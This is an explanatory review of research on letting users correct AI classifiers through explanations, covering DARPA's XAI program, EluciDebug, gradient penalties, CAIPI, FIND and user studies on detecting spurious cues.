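# Using explanations to let users correct AI system errors

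## What DARPA asked for and what its program delivered

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to build AI systems whose outputs come with reasons a person can follow. Most work in the field aims to help people understand a system or decide how far to trust it. A smaller line of work aims to let people correct the system when they see from an explanation that something is wrong. In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, named this aim "correctability".

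Suppose an analyst uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to search hours of video for trucks being loaded. It flags a clip of two trucks that are only parked. The analyst can see that the answer is wrong, but without an explanation can't tell why the classifier made the mistake or how to correct it.

An explanation is an account of why the system gave this output. Many explanations refer to input features, which are properties of the input that a model uses, such as a word in a message or a region of an image. An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction. If the attributions for this clip are high for the loading dock behind the trucks and very low for the trucks themselves, the analyst can make a good guess that loading mostly took place at docks in the training clips, so the dock became a spurious cue. A spurious cue is a feature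 that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it.

The analyst's mental model has also changed. A mental model is a user's understanding of how a system works, used to predict what the system will do. The analyst now expects false alarms at docks and missed loadings in open fields, and can check for both.

Users can correct the model with label feedback or feature feedback. Label feedback gives the right answer for the whole example, such as "no loading here". Feature feedback specifies which input features should count and how much, such as "ignore the dock". A label is easy to give, and almost any classifier can learn from one, but many different changes to the model would fit it. The model might learn that these particular trucks are never loading and still rely on docks everywhere else. Feature feedback addresses the fault directly, provided that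 the attribution was accurate and the training method can use a remark about docks, which ordinary training cannot.

### The announcement of August 2016

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016 as DARPA-BAA-16-53. It sought machine learning techniques and interfaces that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA defined an end user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions, such as an intelligence analyst or the test operator of an autonomous vehicle. It added in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this user is an expert in the subject matter but not in machine learning or AI. Correcting a system is much harder for such a user. An engineer who learns about the dock can collect new clips,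 rewrite the training code and start again, while the analyst can use only what the interface offers.

DARPA expected a trade-off, because the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, and it suggested three ways around it. Developers could train neural networks to learn more explainable features, build models with a structure that people can read directly, or treat an existing model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation by experimenting on it. The last approach is awkward for correction, because editing the approximation does not change the original model. For the interface, DARPA pointed to a 2015 prototype by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, in which users correct an email classifier word by word, and asked for work that went beyond it.

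The program manager, David Gunning, briefed prospective bidders the next day. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) sorted the measures of a good explanation into five groups. The right-hand column below applies each group to the trucks.

| Group | DARPA's measures | With the truck classifier |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is | The analyst rates the explanation that points to the dock |
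| Mental model | Understanding single decisions and the overall model; judging strengths and weaknesses; predicting what the system will do and how to intervene | The analyst predicts which clips the classifier will get wrong |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and work | The analyst throws out more false alarms |
| Trust assessment | Appropriate future use and trust | The analyst stops relying on alerts that come from docks |
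| Correctability | Identifying errors, correcting errors, continuous training | The analyst spots the reliance on docks, gets the classifier to drop it and goes on teaching it |

A user can do well on the first four groups while the classifier stays unchanged, but correctability requires the system to change. The analyst may understand the fault perfectly and get more done by working around it. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review from the program, the reasoning behind the first four groups is that explanations should lead to better mental models and better performance, which should in turn lead to appropriate trust.

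DARPA was tentative from the start about letting users correct errors. The announcement's list of what explanations should convey to users ends with "perhaps how to correct the system's mistakes". It ranks the measures roughly by difficulty, with the ability to identify and correct mistakes as the most sophisticated, and says that correcting them "would be beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques". Gunning's slides mark correctability as "Extra Credit", and his November 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, kept the label.

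Both sets of slides also contain a small mismatch between a question and its answer. They show a user of present-day AI with six questions, the last of which is "How do I correct an error?" Next to it, they show a user of a future explainable system with an answer to each question. The last answer is "I know why you erred," which doesn't tell the user how to correct the error. The evaluation plan has the same gap, because none of its seven steps has a user alter the model. Developers train a model and attach an interface, users work with the result, and an evaluator measures how well the model learned and how much the explanations helped.

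### What the program delivered

Work began in May 2017. Eleven teams built explainable systems, one more studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Some of the teams planned for users to correct their systems. In the 2017 update, Gunning described a University of Texas at Dallas project that would let users explore and correct the underlying model, and one at the research company PARC with a module for test pilots to refine and train the system.

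Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), who had managed and evaluated the program, reviewed it in *Applied AI Letters*. They counted about 12,700 participants in its user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for instance through the online labor market Amazon Mechanical Turk. The psychology team supplied descriptive models of explanation instead of the computational model DARPA had wanted. The program also found evidence that training a system to explain itself can make it more accurate, contrary to the expected trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

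Under the original plan, each team would spend 18 months on its own test problems and then 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator. The program dropped the common problems because its managers came to think that trying many approaches across many domains was more valuable. For the final year, the evaluator devised a scoring system that graded the design of each team's user study, from the choice of task and participants to the analysis. This was a reasonable way to get sound experiments out of eleven very different projects. It also meant giving up the comparison that would have mattered most for correctability, which was to give users of different systems the same faults and count how many they fixed.

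The retrospective singles out one result close to correction, a finding by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that users trust a system more when it can take their advice than when it only explains itself. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020), a DARPA-funded Berkeley paper, fits that description. It presents a driving model that first puts what it sees into words ("the road is wet"), then turns the sentence into a command ("slow down"), and then steers accordingly. The model was trained on about 7,000 dashcam videos in which human annotators had described what the driver did and why. Their pairs of observation and action served as general advice, of the sort a driving instructor might give. The median error in the predicted path was 1.35 meters for a comparison model that took only four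 fixed navigation commands and the car's speed, and 0.81 meters with the advice added.

The trust result comes from a separate, much smaller test in a driving simulator. The car failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. It failed less often after the researchers gave it a sentence of advice, either "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people recruited online rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Ten saw only the car's behavior. The other ten saw the behavior with explanations, and then saw the car before and after it received advice. The paper's supplemental material describes the design in more detail (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020). Explanations raised trust slightly, and watching the car accept advice raised it "significantly", though the paper names no statistical test.

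Ten ratings per condition is weak evidence, and the design does not show what caused the extra trust. People who have just watched a car stop at a light it ran a minute earlier have a good reason to trust it more, with or without an explanation on the screen, and no group saw the advice without the explanations. More important for correctability, the advice did not change the trained model. It only supplied an observation the car had missed at that moment, and the judges did not give it themselves. The test provides no evidence that the car would stop at the next red light in the rain without being told.

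Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether users fix errors, and satisfaction is a worse one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested explanations from an assistant that teaches chess and argue that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not they are good, or even correct. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it. Researchers have still mostly used the easier measures. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, sorts the criteria in use into trust and reliance, understanding and mental models, satisfaction and usability, and task performance. These match DARPA's first four groups almost exactly, but none of them covers correctability.

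### After-Action Review for AI

The program produced a controlled experiment with clear results on identifying errors, the first part of correctability. Researchers at Oregon State University ran it after explanations on their own had proved somewhat disappointing. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues report in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* that 124 people first watched an agent, a program that chooses its own actions, play a simple strategy game. Some saw heat maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bar charts of the rewards it expected, and others saw both or neither. Only the people who saw both had a significantly better mental model of the agent than those who saw neither. In every group, people's success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another.

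After a second study, the researchers concluded that participants had to work out how the agent reasoned while also inventing a method for doing so. The team therefore gave them a method, After-Action Review for AI, adapted from a debriefing procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s. It has seven steps. A facilitator defines the domain and explains the agent's objective. Then, for each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what should have happened, and an assessor states what did happen, why it happened and what can be learned from it. Finally, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

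Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI, which is close to DARPA's definition of the user. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use the procedure and 32 to a control group. Both groups watched an agent play a two-lane battle game built on *StarCraft II* and saw the same explanation, a tree showing moves the agent had considered, the positions it expected to follow and its estimated chances of winning. The tree contained ten known bugs. In one of them, the agent expected its opponent to have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building for making them, which could make only one per round. Participants clicked on whatever looked wrong and described the problem.

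People who followed the procedure filed 13.2 problem reports on average, against 6.3 in the control group. Their average recall, the share of the ten bugs that they found, was 0.233, nearly three times the control group's 0.080. Their precision, the share of their reports that matched real bugs, was 0.179 against 0.116. All three differences were statistically significant, and the procedure group did better on all ten bugs. The paper describes this group as "almost six times as likely" to find any given bug, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

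Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports matched none. The bugs had arisen naturally in training, but the researchers made the task easier by exaggerating some that pilot participants could hardly ever find and by trimming the tree so that every bug was in view. However, sessions lasted only two hours, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short for the task. The procedure group also spent significantly more time on the work, so some of its advantage may come from extra effort.

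AI experts can do better with this kind of explanation, though they also find it difficult. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), a case study of the same game, a team of AI researchers and developers used the tree to find non-trivial bugs. Some of these did not show in the move the agent chose, so a user who waited for a visibly wrong output would not have looked for them. The case study also warns that searching such a tree without a structured process is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

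Khanna and colleagues limit their claim by comparing finding a fault to identifying a disease, which is necessary for a cure but may not be enough. Participants in the procedure group wrote down what they would change in the agent's decisions but had no way to make those changes.

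## EluciDebug: users correct an email classifier word by word

Years before the strategy-game study, researchers at the same university, Oregon State, built software that let users correct a system themselves. In their approach, called explanatory debugging, the system explains a prediction and the user corrects the system by changing that explanation. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe it as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning, where users train a model through repeated rounds of feedback.

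### The first prototypes

In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) noted that researchers had paid little attention to how end users might tell a learning system more than "right" or "wrong". Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed one way to do this in *Explanatory Debugging*. They argued that when a program learns from one person's data, only that person can judge whether it has learned correctly, and no specialist can repair every user's copy.

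Their prototype, AutoCoder, helped researchers sort passages of a transcript into categories. It listed the words and punctuation that had most influenced each choice. Users could delete items from the list or highlight words that should count. A test with 74 people compared four versions of AutoCoder, which all had these functions; three added further information. Corrections significantly improved the program only in the version that added information about its results, such as how confident it was in each prediction. In that version, accuracy rose by an average of 18% compared with learning from the users' labels alone, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. With the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good.

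Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, then studied where users got stuck. Their new prototype sorted email into folders. When a user asked why a message was going to a particular folder, the prototype showed a row of bars, one for each word, that the user could drag up or down. Eleven pairs of students with no computer science background used it for 40 minutes, talking as they worked. Each pair ran into 29 difficulties on average, almost two for every message they filed.

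Only 12% of the difficulties concerned which way or how far to drag a bar, while 40% concerned which of the messages' roughly 6,000 different words to change. A further 28% arose because changing one word affected predictions for many messages, or did not affect the message the pair cared about. Participants most often wanted concrete advice on what to change and a preview of the effect.

### Principles for explanations and corrections

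*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out seven principles and presents EluciDebug, a mock email program built to follow them. The first three principles cover the explanation, and the other four cover the correction.

| Principle | Requirement | In EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Explain the model as it really works | A word cloud shows how strongly each word in the message counted |
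| Be complete | Leave out nothing the model uses | The screen lists every word in the model and shows the effect of folder size |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation easy to take in | The model starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let users correct the explanation directly | Users add words, remove them or drag their bars |
| Be reversible | Let users take back a harmful correction | An undo button goes back any number of steps |
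| Always honor feedback | Give every correction a real effect | Later labels do not wear away changes to words |
| Show incremental changes | Make small effects visible | Arrows mark each rise or fall in confidence, and a gray background marks changed predictions |

Some of the principles came from earlier failures. One Oregon State prototype combined the weight a user gave a word with the program's own estimate, and frustrated users felt that it was disobeying them. Kulesza and colleagues grouped the last four principles under the heading "Correctability", and DARPA used the same word a year later for its hardest measure of an explanation.

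The principles also conflict with each other. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found in *Too much, too little, or just right?* that people built the best mental models from the most complete explanations, but a complete explanation of a classifier that uses thousands of words would overwhelm users. EluciDebug limits its classifier to the ten words that best separate the two folders, so a complete explanation stays short. In offline tests, the classifier did no better with fifty words. This approach works because the classifier is simple enough to explain with a list of word weights, which a neural network doesn't have. According to Teso and colleagues, no general method yet satisfies all the principles.

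### What happens when a user drags a bar

EluciDebug uses multinomial naive Bayes, a classifier that works by counting words. For each folder, it takes the folder's share of the labeled messages and multiplies it by the probability of every word in the new message. The folder with the larger product wins. The probability of word w in folder c is

Pr(w|c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labeled messages, and p is a pseudo-count, the number of imaginary occurrences added to the real ones. The sums run over all the words in the model. Normally p is 1 for every word. Without the pseudo-count, a word that had never occurred in a folder would have a probability of zero there, and that zero would cancel the evidence from all the other words. When a user drags a word's bar upward for one folder, EluciDebug raises the word's p for that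 folder.

For example, suppose the model has ten words, the hockey and baseball folders are the same size, each folder contains 100 word occurrences, and every p is 1. "Tiger" occurs four times in hockey and never in baseball. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 100), or 5/110, in hockey and 1/110 in baseball. A message containing only "tiger" therefore has a 5/6 (83%) probability of being about hockey.

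The user knows that the Tigers are a baseball team and drags the baseball bar up until p is 12. The baseball probability of "tiger" becomes 12/121, and the message is now only 31% likely to be about hockey.

As a side effect, the correction lowers the probability of every other baseball word by about 9%, because the denominator for baseball has grown from 110 to 121. These reductions multiply across the words in a message, so a message of five other words that was evenly balanced between the folders is now 62% likely to be about hockey, although it never mentions tigers.

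A correction could also lose its effect as the user labels more messages. If every count grew tenfold and "tiger" still never occurred in baseball, a p of 12 would carry much less weight and the prediction for the message would return to 78% hockey. EluciDebug prevents this by recalculating p as the counts grow, so that the correction keeps its relative weight. But a mistaken correction also keeps its weight until the user changes it, however much evidence builds up against it.

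### The experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The classifier had to sort messages from two online discussion groups, one about hockey and one about baseball. It began with ten labeled messages, five on each sport, and participants could use another 1,185 unlabeled ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full prototype. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

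On average, people with the full prototype added 34.5 words, adjusted a word's importance 18.3 times and removed 7.4 of the classifier's ten initial words. They labeled 47 messages, while the control group labeled 182.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The EluciDebug group finished with an average of 0.85 and the control group with 0.77, and each action by the EluciDebug group raised the score about twice as much as an action by the control group. However, the control group's classifiers always used ten words, while the EluciDebug group's used about 36 on average after users had added and removed words.

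The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages. The control group then scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group 0.87. The control group did better because labeling was quick and it had more labels. It never did better after the same number of actions. Labeling would be less practical for someone who has just created a folder and has only a few messages to put in it, the situation Kulesza and colleagues had in mind.

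The 0.87 result also complicates the case for explanatory debugging, because the retraining used only labels and ignored the changes to words. With the full vocabulary, the EluciDebug group's few labels produced classifiers about as good as the ones the group had corrected by hand. The experiment did not establish whether those corrections would have improved the full-vocabulary classifier too.

In the mental-model test, participants imagined software that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis, and said how it would classify twelve others and why. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the control group averaged 10.4. Most of the difference came from words that occurred in the training messages but had no obvious link to either sport, on which the groups scored 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. Such words are likely spurious cues, so this part of the test is the most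 relevant to finding errors. However, some of the EluciDebug group's advantage may come from reading a chart of the important words, which they had in front of them during the test and the control group did not.

Neither group understood the role of folder size. The EluciDebug group scored 1.8 out of 8 on it, even though an explanation of it had appeared on screen for every message. Across all participants, those with better mental models tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was modest, at 0.28.

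A larger limitation is that the experiment can't show how much of the gain in accuracy came from understanding the classifier and how much from having a better way to instruct it. The EluciDebug group had both explanations and the power to correct individual words, and the control group had neither.

### Separating explanation from correction

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately, again with hockey and baseball messages and a naive Bayes classifier. Participants reviewed 20 predictions. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message, and half saw no explanation. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words that should count and the sport they pointed to. The researchers ran the experiment twice with 180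 people each time, first with a classifier that was 76.5% accurate and then with one that was 94.4% accurate.

Feedback improved the weaker classifier considerably, raising its accuracy to an average of 83.6% with labels and 86.2% with words. Seeing explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Participants apparently relied on what they already knew about the two sports, since 77% of the words they named were not among the three words the classifier would have highlighted.

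This suggests that much of EluciDebug's gain in accuracy came from the word corrections. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback only after the session, so participants couldn't see a correction take effect and build on it, which is central to explanatory debugging. Participants could also suggest good words but not remove bad ones. Anyone who follows hockey can suggest "goalie" without help, but a user needs an explanation to discover that the classifier is relying on a word that has nothing to do with sport.

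Explanations made people more frustrated with the weaker classifier. Of those who saw explanations, 81% gave reasons that amounted to saying it was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who saw none. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration. With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration.

After working with the weaker classifier, 53% of the participants who had given no feedback still expected it to correctly classify a message it had earlier misclassified. Some thought it would learn from its mistakes by itself. This misunderstanding could keep users from noticing that a correction had failed.

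### When corrections make a classifier worse

A user who keeps adjusting a classifier until it labels the messages on the screen correctly may overfit it, so that it improves on those messages but not on new ones. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, looked for this problem with 25 people who had some training in machine learning. Each received a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive from negative ones. They decided whether to keep or delete each of 56 words, and saw how each decision would change the F1 score on a separate set of 100 reviews.

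The average score rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews and fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that played no part in the process. The fall was small enough to be due to chance, but the improvement that participants had seen on their screens did not appear in the larger set. Wu and colleagues point out that EluciDebug kept no separate set of messages for feedback, so its users would have had no warning if their improvements also failed to carry over to other messages.

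The researchers then simulated users in 97,200 runs, varying the data, the algorithm and the method of choosing words. Overall, the simulated users' word choices made no reliable difference. The choices helped when there were 500 labeled examples, with a fifth used for feedback, and did harm when there were 5,000.

These results don't refute explanatory debugging, because the 25 participants had limited explanations and controls. They saw scores and short extracts containing each word, but they weren't told how the classifier used the word, and they couldn't add words or adjust their importance. Wu and colleagues accept that better explanations might lead to better decisions.

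The studies do agree that word corrections are most useful when the classifier has learned from few messages. EluciDebug started with ten labeled messages. In Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, naming words raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points when the classifier had learned from 16 messages, but by only 1.4 points when it had learned from 200. This may be because naive Bayes relies on word counts, which are largely accidental when there are few messages. A user who knows the subject can supply what the counts lack, but this helps less as messages accumulate and the counts come to contain most of that knowledge.

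All three experiments measured accuracy on messages or reviews from the same collections as the training data, which is a poor test of whether users can remove a spurious cue. If a cue runs through the whole collection, it helps the classifier on the test too, so a user who rightly deletes it will lower the score. Smith-Renner and colleagues also deleted the sender lines to stop the classifier from learning email addresses, which removed one likely spurious cue before any participant could find it.

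## Correcting neural networks through their explanations

EluciDebug's users could drag a bar for "tiger" because naive Bayes stores a separate number for each word in each folder. A neural network has no such number and instead passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and transforms the total. The influence of "tiger" depends on thousands of weights that also process other words, and it changes with the rest of the message. An attribution method can still draw a bar for the word, but the bar only shows the word's influence, and dragging it would not change the network.

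Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to apply a user's correction. The three main ones are adding a penalty to training, adding new training examples, and switching off part of the network.

### Penalizing wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the penalty, with some of their funding from DARPA. They explain a prediction with input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input feature changed slightly. The user marks the features that should not matter, and training then minimizes

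L = −Σ y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) · ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

Here n runs over the examples, d over the input features x and k over the classes. ŷ is the predicted probability of a class, and y is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. A is 1 wherever the user has marked a feature as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The second grows when the network is sensitive to a marked feature, and the third keeps the weights θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

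For example, suppose the truck classifier has only two inputs, one for loading activity and one for a dock, each +1 if present and −1 if absent. In the training clips the two always agree. A sound model gives loading a weight of 2 and the dock a weight of 0, and a faulty model does the reverse. Both assign a loading clip an 88% probability of showing loading, so the first term is 0.13 for both, and training on the labels alone would not favor either. The user then marks the dock. The gradient inside the second term is the dock's weight times (1 − 2 × 0.88), which is 0 for the sound model and −1.52 for the faulty one. Squaring these gives penalties of 0 and 2.32. If λ₁ is 1 and we leave out the third term, which is the same for both, the faulty model's loss rises to 2.45 while the sound model's stays at 0.13.

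Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features because people's marks can be imprecise and a feature may be irrelevant in one example but relevant in another. Developers normally tune settings like λ₁ for accuracy on held-out data, which is unreliable if those data contain the same spurious cue. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

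The best-known test used Decoy MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained normally got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network reaches on digits without squares. In another test, two rules sorted a set of small colored images equally well. Marking 50 images, about 0.2% of the data, was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included marked images. Otherwise, the switch required about 1,000 marked images.

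No users took part in these tests. The researchers had planted the squares, so they knew exactly what to mark. They also acknowledge that people would find individual pixels hard to mark, because a single pixel means little to them.

They proposed training a series of networks when nobody knows which features to mark. After each round, the method automatically marks the features with the largest gradients, so that the next network has to rely on others. An expert then compares the networks and picks the one that relies on the most sensible features. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round restored full accuracy, but by the last round the networks sometimes used the squares again.

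*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports a training method that did better than gradient regularization on three datasets with strong spurious cues.

### Adding counterexamples

A gradient penalty works only for models that have gradients. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, presented CAIPI, which works with any classifier because it changes only the training data. It extends active learning, in which the system chooses the examples that a person should label. The loop runs as follows:

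1. CAIPI trains the classifier on the labeled examples.
2. It picks an unlabeled example, typically one on which the classifier is unsure.
3. It predicts the label and explains the prediction with LIME, a method that varies parts of the input, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.
4. The user checks both. If the prediction is wrong, the user gives the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes irrelevant parts, the user marks those parts. If both are right, the user does nothing.
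5. For each marked part, CAIPI makes copies of the example in which that part varies and the label stays the same. It adds them to the training data and starts again.

If the user marks the dock in a correctly classified clip of loading, the copies might show the same trucks in front of a field, a wall and a street, all labeled "loading". Because only the background differs between the copies, training on them pushes the classifier toward ignoring the background.

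CAIPI doesn't ask for a corrected explanation when the prediction is wrong. The analyst who sees a false alarm about two parked trucks could therefore only relabel the clip, and would have to wait for a correct prediction to say anything about docks. The copies may also be hard to make, because replacing the background of a video clip is much harder than replacing a gray square.

Teso and Kersting tested the counterexamples on pictures of clothing with the same kind of decoy squares. Without corrections, the network's test accuracy was 48%. One counterexample for every training image raised it to 82%, and more counterexamples raised it above the 85% achieved with the gradient penalty. A program with access to the location of every square made these corrections. A person would have had to mark tens of thousands of images, or the system would have needed a way to apply one mark to many images.

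The classifier must also be able to represent the rule the user has in mind. On the colored images from Ross and colleagues' test, counterexamples had little effect on a classifier that tends to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly steered a similar classifier that favors a few features.

*Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025) describes software for correcting systems that divide an image into regions such as sky, trees and buildings. When a person relabels a region, the software applies the same correction to similar regions in other images, so people don't have to correct each image by hand. The paper reports a gain of up to 9 points in the overlap between predicted and true regions, with a third to a quarter of the annotation effort of standard retraining. However, the software finds similar regions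 by their color and texture. If the original error was to label everything blue as sky, the software could find regions that really are sky and wrongly relabel them.

### Switching off internal features

Both of these methods work on one example at a time. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) instead lets people inspect the whole network. The text classifiers in the paper have 30 internal features, which are patterns of activity that ideally correspond to recognizable concepts. Each feature responds to certain phrases of two to four words. FIND shows people a word cloud of the training phrases that activate a feature most strongly. People choose the class that the cloud suggests, and FIND switches the feature off if their choice differs from the class that the feature supports in the network.

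FIND switches features off using Q, a grid of ones and zeros in the network's last layer. This layer normally computes a score for each class, Wf + b, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Here f holds the values of the 30 features, W their weights for each class, and b a constant for each class. FIND replaces W with W ⊙ Q, which multiplies each weight by the matching entry of Q, so setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes its influence. FIND then retrains the last layer on the original data so that the remaining features can make up for the loss.

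Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered each question. In the first experiment, they rated how well each word cloud fit its class in a classifier of restaurant reviews. Switching off the ten best-rated features lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, and switching off the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743, so the workers could tell useful features from useless ones. The result did not hold for a bidirectional LSTM, another kind of network, where switching off the ten middle-rated features hurt performance more than switching off the ten best. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds did not describe that network accurately.

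The second experiment aimed to reduce gender bias in two classifiers. One labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and the other labeled texts as abusive or not. Each gap in the table is the sum of how far the error rates for texts about men and for texts about women differ from the overall rate, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Measure | Original | Workers' choices | One annotator's choices |
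|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse | False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| | False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| | F1 score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| Abusive or not | False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| | False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| | F1 score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The workers made the first classifier fairer and the second one less fair. In both cases they kept features whose phrases mixed gender with the subject, such as "his surgical expertise", although the researchers had told them not to treat gendered words as evidence. The researchers then had one annotator switch off every feature that prominently involved gendered words. Because the annotator knew which fault to look for, this reduced both gaps for both classifiers, but it also removed 18 of the abuse classifier's 30 features and lowered its F1 by four points.

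Unlike the email studies, the third experiment included a test on data from a different source. The classifier learned to tell Christian from atheist posts in online discussion groups, and many of its features for atheism responded to the names of people who posted there, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' choices switched off about 14 features on average. The F1 score on posts from the same groups fell from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages about the two subjects it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. Removing a spurious cue should produce this pattern, and here ordinary people removed one by reading explanations.

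The method needs a network small enough for people to inspect its features. BERT-base, a widely used language model at the time, has 768 features at the same point in the network, and a single feature may detect several patterns, some useful and some harmful. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies a similar idea to image classifiers that reach their decisions through a layer of concepts. The users who marked the concepts they considered spurious in its six debugging sessions were computer science graduate students, not end users in DARPA's sense.

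### Whether people notice the errors

The penalty and the counterexamples repair a network well once somebody has marked the right feature. Whether users would mark it is less certain.

Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 students from an introductory course on deep learning. The students watched a simulated system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, and they knew the correct rule, which was that both top corners had to be white. They saw the same predictions three times: without explanations, with explanations that eventually highlighted the two top corners, and with explanations that never did. Without explanations, 35% of the students believed that the system had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the corners and 12% when they never did. The explanations moved opinion in the right direction, but the differences amount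 to only a few people, and the students did not correct the system. In all the tests of whether corrections improve a model, the corrections came from a program that made no mistakes and missed nothing.

Explanations can also make errors look more acceptable. In two experiments in *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), a total of 349 people rated the correctness of a network's readings of handwritten digits on a scale of 1 to 5. Some saw the three training images that best explained each reading. If the network had read a 6 as a 0, for instance, they saw zeros from the training data that looked like sixes. People who saw these examples rated wrong readings as more correct than those who did not, with averages of 1.82 against 1.62 in the first experiment and 1.40 against 1.24 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. The examples did not affect ratings of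 correct readings.

The effect is small, and people still rated the errors as clearly wrong. Everyone is also an expert at reading digits. Ford and colleagues suggest that the examples showed the network working consistently from misleading data, which is a fair point in its favor. But an explanation that makes an error seem excusable could also make a user less inclined to correct it. The experiments did not test this, since participants only gave ratings.

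The students in the CAIPI questionnaire had the large advantage of knowing the right rule. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users don't know what to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted cue: a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before, and only some knew that there might be spurious cues.

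Among those who didn't know, the median rating for faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people hesitate but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who did know, only the group using TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, so it can confirm a suspicion only if the user already has one.

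In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, attribution maps also often highlighted the tag when the classifier did not use it, so a user might correct a problem that did not exist. No method dealt reliably with the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

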